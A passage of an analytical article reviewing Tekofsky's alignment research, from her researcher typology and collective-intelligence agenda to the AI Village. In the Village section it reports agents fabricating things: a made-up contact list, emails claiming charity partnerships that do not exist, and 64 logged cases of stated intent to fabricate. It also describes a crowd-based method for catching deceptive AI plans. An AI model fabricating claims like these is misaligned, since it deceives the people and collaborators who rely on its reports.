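- Fatalists think we are doomed and shouldn't even try.

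The typology covers the third and fourth groups in most detail, and in Tekofsky's view they made up most of LessWrong. She compares their views on how close to AGI researchers must get to solve alignment, and how close they can get before the danger is unacceptable. If the first point comes well before the second, there is a period when AI is advanced enough to learn from and still safe enough to study. Her second objection to OpenAI was in effect that nobody had shown such a period exists.

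Dan H, a commenter, objected that Tekofsky had described OpenAI's empiricists, not empiricists in general. He wrote that other empirical researchers reduce risk without making AI much more capable, for example by looking for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave or by training models to say only what they hold to be true. Tekofsky asked whether any of them believed such work could solve all of alignment. His objection still holds, because her definition said that empiricists accept progress in capabilities as a necessary risk. She had herself wondered whether the typology would only encourage stereotypes.

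A reader of the review objected to the word "rationalist". Tekofsky had said in a footnote that she meant it in the general philosophical sense, which she thought was closely related to LessWrong's. The reader replied that philosophical rationalists such as Plato distrusted the senses, while LessWrong's rationalists mostly side with the empiricists. She thanked the reader, admitted she had been confused, and said she had first thought of contrasting empiricists with theorists. The table in her typology uses the word "Theorists".

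### How well she kept the promises

Tekofsky kept her promise of transparency better than her other promises. She wrote about spending a month failing to define intelligence, accepted corrections in public, and disclosed that her reviewers had led her to drop two incorrect claims from the OpenAI review. She didn't say what the claims were, which would have helped readers who wanted to learn from her mistakes. The reviewers improved the published review, but it shows less of her confusion than the rough December post does. That post has the lowest karma in the series, so readers evidently preferred the polished work.

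Her record on exploration is mixed. Reviewing a well-known plan was useful practice, but by her own scheme it was a known path, and much of her work on intelligence turned out to be close to existing research. Her least familiar direction was human collective intelligence, the ability of people to solve problems together. By January she was trying to increase it so that people could better tackle alignment. She documented less than she had promised, writing seven posts in about twenty-six weeks. She also didn't say whether she dropped the question of what intelligence is because she considered it a dead end or because she had become more interested in something else.

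Tekofsky produced the least toward the overall model of alignment she had promised. *Three Alignment Schemas & Their Problems* came early in the series, but the schemas don't appear again in her December post, the typology or the review. The typology maps researchers and their beliefs, so it can't show how a piece of work helps solve alignment. She did pass her own test of being able to explain why she had spent a month on something. In the review, she argued that you need a strong concept of intelligence to predict how an alignment strategy will turn out. But the concept she used there was new, and she admitted that her thoughts on the subject still weren't entirely coherent.

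She had made the promises partly out of fear that approval would steer her research. At the end of the review, she asked readers how she had done and said their feedback would decide whether she continued with collective intelligence or changed direction. That looks like what she had feared, although asking whether your arguments are sound is different from asking what people want to read next. The votes favoured more reviews of famous plans. Her post on collective intelligence had the second-lowest karma on LessWrong and the lowest score on the Alignment Forum, but she continued with the subject in *United We Align*.

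## After the grant: collective intelligence research and the AI Village

In 2023 Tekofsky turned her interest in collective intelligence into a full research agenda. *United We Align* treats humanity as a network, with people as the nodes and all communication between them as the connections. The network's intelligence depends on how many people it contains, how capable they are, and how well they work together, which she calls quantity, quality and coordination. Improving any of the three should increase what she named collective human intelligence (CHI).

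Her practical reason for wanting to do this was to speed up alignment research and so gain time before AGI arrives. She also wanted to learn how people come to care about helping each other, in case AI developers could copy the process. She meant care that comes from instinct and emotion, such as a mother's willingness to die for her child, rather than calculated trade. Artificial neural networks began with a rough idea of how brains work, and she hoped alignment could similarly start from human cooperation.

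Her main example of good coordination was FoldIt, an online game in which players solve protein-folding puzzles. By her account, the players solved problems that had stumped specialists for years, and their output grew in proportion to their number. People who rate an AI's outputs for training work separately, so adding raters produces more ratings but doesn't let them judge anything harder than one person could. One reader had wanted a FoldIt for alignment "for ages", but alignment proposals have no equivalent of the automatic score a computer can give a folded protein.

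### Six experiments

Tekofsky proposed six experiments:

- Add Top Minds: interest leading researchers from unrelated fields in alignment.
- Enhance Selection: use language models to find traits in researchers' writing that predict success, so that funders and training programmes can look for them.
- Enhance Training: run sessions to strengthen such traits, starting with creativity, the habit of foreseeing failures, and emotional resilience.
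- Coordinate Researchers: build shared tools, such as a dictionary whose users vote on definitions of alignment terms.
- Coordinate Crowds: have groups of people check an AI's plans by trying to reconstruct them.
- Model Interhuman Alignment: turn research on the bond between parent and child into algorithms, then do the same for groupthink and other ways in which people influence each other.

She planned the first in stages. She would email five to ten distinguished researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, send them a ten-minute introduction to alignment, and interview those who agreed for an hour. If the interviews were useful, she would approach the top 200 minds in the world. The field would gain two exceptional researchers if 1 percent of them switched to alignment, and ten if 5 percent did. She would lose only two to four weeks if nobody agreed to an interview, and one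 or two months if the interviews led nowhere.

But she gave no evidence for the 1 to 5 percent, and the Berkeley interviews couldn't have provided much. Ten interviews have about a 60 percent chance of converting nobody even at a 5 percent rate, and about a 90 percent chance at 1 percent. She also assumed that a Nobel laureate who spent long enough in any other field would be a top researcher there too. Great scientists rely on decades of knowledge and judgement about one subject as well as intelligence, and that knowledge and judgement may not carry over.

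The only trial she reported was for Enhance Selection. She gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, summaries of one popular and one unpopular Alignment Forum post, and it correctly guessed which was which, as a random guess would half the time. A bigger problem is that she was trying to predict popularity. In her best case, the experiment would produce a model that predicts an essay's popularity from qualities the field could then select for or teach. This would have made approval part of how the field chooses and trains new researchers, though in December 2022 she had worried that approval would steer them.

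Coordinate Crowds was her alternative to OpenAI's plan to use AI assistants as overseers. The organisers would take an AI's plan, make many randomly altered versions, and give each person a different one to improve. If people still ended up with the same plan, it would probably be good on its merits. If they didn't, the original plan might be deceptive, and nobody should carry it out. Tekofsky saw that people might reconstruct the deception along with the plan, that the alterations might make the plan impossible to recover, and that the process might be too slow and expensive. It could also raise many false alarms, because people often disagree about the best plan even when nobody is deceiving them.

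For this agenda, she replaced her earlier principles of transparency, exploration and paradigmicity with playfulness, iteration and collaboration. She described playfulness as exploration driven entirely by curiosity. Iteration meant starting small and failing often, which would give her more data and more contact with reality. She chose collaboration because a project about collective intelligence should itself use collective intelligence. She didn't say why she dropped the old principles. Playfulness is close to exploration, and iteration adds the quick feedback that her first set lacked. None of the new principles replaces paradigmicity, the only earlier principle she had strongly recommended to others.

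### Objections to the agenda

Tekofsky acknowledged that four of the agenda's six experiments don't address alignment directly and only help other people to work on it. If everyone did that, she wrote, the field would become a "pyramid scheme of impact" in which people recruit recruiters and nobody solves the problem. She accepted this argument in general but thought her projects targeted neglected areas. She counted about 300 alignment researchers, compared with roughly 100,000 people making AI more capable, so a few good recruiters were probably worth having.

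She also expected that a year of work would probably produce no positive results. She defended the risk as she had defended exploration in 2022. She claimed only that few people had tried her direction, not that it was unusually promising. Neglect alone is a weak reason to choose a direction, because people may have been right to avoid it.

Her last worry was that people might keep up with AI only by using AI. She argued that even then, any gain in human collective intelligence would multiply the benefit of safe AI assistance.

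The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed Tekofsky's premise that humanity is far more intelligent than a single human. He agreed that humanity knows more than any one person and is better at designing complicated machines such as rockets. But he thought it was arguably worse than an average person at pursuing long-term goals coherently, setting priorities, finding the truth about emotionally loaded subjects, and thinking quickly. For example, he said humanity was on course to destroy itself by building unaligned AGI, which he thought a handful of the most sensible people on a desert island would easily avoid. Tekofsky agreed wholeheartedly and added his comment as a footnote. His list weakens her description of humanity as the most general intelligence in existence, but it arguably strengthens her case for studying coordination, because most of the failures he listed are coordination failures.

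Another commenter said that treating humanity as a model of alignment is circular, since a humanity that built an AI that killed everyone would not have been aligned. Someone replied that people do share the goal of not killing everyone and might fail only because they can't tell which designs are safe. That reply is right about intentions, but it also means that copying human cooperation into an AI wouldn't be enough to make it safe.

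### Whether social sensitivity makes groups smarter

A more specific objection concerned Tekofsky's evidence that coordination matters more than ability. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues gave varied tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five (*Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, 2010). Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor, called c by analogy with the g factor behind IQ tests, accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in scores.

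Tekofsky cited a correlation of 0.26 between a group's performance and its members' average social sensitivity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.15 for average intelligence and 0.19 for the smartest member's intelligence. These numbers raise doubts about her plan to recruit geniuses, but they are imprecise. By a rough calculation from the sample size, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.4 for social sensitivity and from 0 to 0.3 for average intelligence. The study therefore doesn't establish which matters more.

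A reader pointed her to a failed replication by Bates and Gupta, who had run three studies with 312 people. They found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that how equally members shared the conversation made no difference. Social sensitivity, which both teams measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes, affected only one group task. The replication also had a weakness, its small samples of 26, 40 and 40 groups. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) calculated in *g versus c* that each study had less than an even chance of detecting a moderate correlation.

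Rowe and colleagues collected 19 samples totaling 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the c factor every time they tried, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. This is a good reason not to rely on the original work, but it doesn't show that the work was bad, because the independent teams often used different tasks and two of the failures came from batteries of only three tests.

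In the pooled results, the c factor had a correlation of 0.26 with how well groups did on a separate task, and average IQ only 0.06, which seems to support Woolley. However, all but one of the studies behind the 0.26 came from Woolley and her colleagues, and three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at about 0.28. Rowe and colleagues also found that around 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. They concluded that a general factor may exist but that organisations shouldn't adopt the idea without better evidence.

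Later work gives little support to the part Tekofsky used. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between collective intelligence and social sensitivity, turn-taking or the share of women in a group. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that many people score near the top of the eyes test, so the test may not distinguish well between them. Groups may have something like a general ability, but there is no good evidence that social sensitivity contributes more to it than intelligence does.

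Her agenda does not rest on this finding alone, since FoldIt and her observation that research groups rarely become more productive beyond about 25 members are separate arguments for better coordination. But without Woolley's result, she had less reason to rank coordination above ability. Tekofsky thanked the reader and said she would look into the replication the following week. The agenda still cites the 2010 study without a caveat.

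### The AI Village

Tekofsky had hoped to spend a year on the six experiments. It isn't clear how many of them she ran or what else she did between publishing the agenda and 2025. By then she was writing about the AI Village, a project in which AI models from rival companies share a group chat and work on the same goals. Her recap of the first season, a charity fundraiser, is among the earliest articles listed on AI Digest's *Village blog*.

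She is a member of technical staff at Sage, the charity that runs the Village and AI Digest. AI Digest is a website that explains AI progress to policymakers and the public, and has interactive demonstrations of what current models can do.

The Village runs AI agents, language models that can operate a computer on their own. Each has its own machine, internet access, a Google workspace and a memory that carries over between days. Every one to four weeks, the staff set a new open-ended goal, such as reducing global poverty or building an audience for a newsletter, and anyone can watch the agents online. The project began in April 2025 with four agents running two hours a day. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by 2026 it had 27 agents running eight hours a day. Kokotajlo, who had criticised Tekofsky's agenda, donated $100,000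 to the project. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he made a "wild" guess that AI safety funders should give it about $4 million a year.

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews nine months in which 19 models worked on 16 goals. She calls the results existence proofs, meaning they show what agents can do but not how often they would do it. The Village has only one copy of each model, so odd behaviour may come from the model or from something in that copy's memory. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its own misclicks as software bugs and then expected more bugs.

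Some of the failures spread from one agent to another. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. The others believed it, and they lost more than eight hours as a result. But sharing information sometimes helped. In a contest to win as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher than they would have alone. When the staff repeated the contest without the shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it chose.

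The staff also gave some of the Village's goals to single agents, which typically did about as well as the whole group. In the terms of *United We Align*, adding agents increased quantity, but they coordinated too poorly to make much use of it. Tekofsky doesn't make this connection herself, and she mentions only a few single-agent runs.

She and her colleagues also looked for deception. Anthropic's Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims such as partnerships with charities. Only dozens arrived, because most of the addresses didn't exist. The staff searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. That rate is a poor measure of how often the agents misled people, because it leaves out false claims made without a stated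 intention to fabricate, which accounted for much of the misinformation in the Village.

### A second fundraiser and a leader

The agents repeated the charity fundraiser in 2026 with newer models and raised $510, down from about $2,000 the year before. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, since viewers had been the main donors in 2025. People could also chat with the agents and help them during the first fundraiser but not the second, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

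The newer agents produced more impressive material, including a promotional video and a quiz, but aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Tekofsky's explanation is plausible, but the models, rules and audience all changed between the two years, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The drop is poor evidence that the models had become less capable.

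In July 2026, Tekofsky reported in *AIs finetune their own leader* that the staff had asked five models to fine-tune a leader for themselves, which means training an existing model further on examples of how it should behave. The agents first chose a model so small that it could post in the chat but use no other tool. On the third day, the staff told them to use the most capable model available, Kimi K2.6. The agents trained it on only 22 examples, though teaching a model even a simple behaviour usually takes hundreds or thousands.

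The new leader proposed a dashboard of Village statistics and directed the others for 20 hours over five days, often writing in capital letters. The others could have voted the leader out but never did. The dashboard worked, although it counted a human colleague as one of the models.

Tekofsky was surprised by how little the agents wanted from a leader. GPT-5.5 had specified essentially a tool for delegating tasks, but when she asked the same model separately, it argued against micromanagement. She suggests that the Village agents' long histories may have given them simpler preferences, but says it is hard to know from a single run. Rerunning the goal with fresh copies of the same models would help test this. The year before, the agents had been far too ambitious. They planned a study with 90 experimental conditions and more than 200 participants, then recruited 39 people and left out the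 control condition.

Tekofsky is also a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with people already in the field. In *United We Align*, she had named MATS among the programmes that rely on mentors to judge which skills to teach, because nobody had established which traits make a good alignment researcher.
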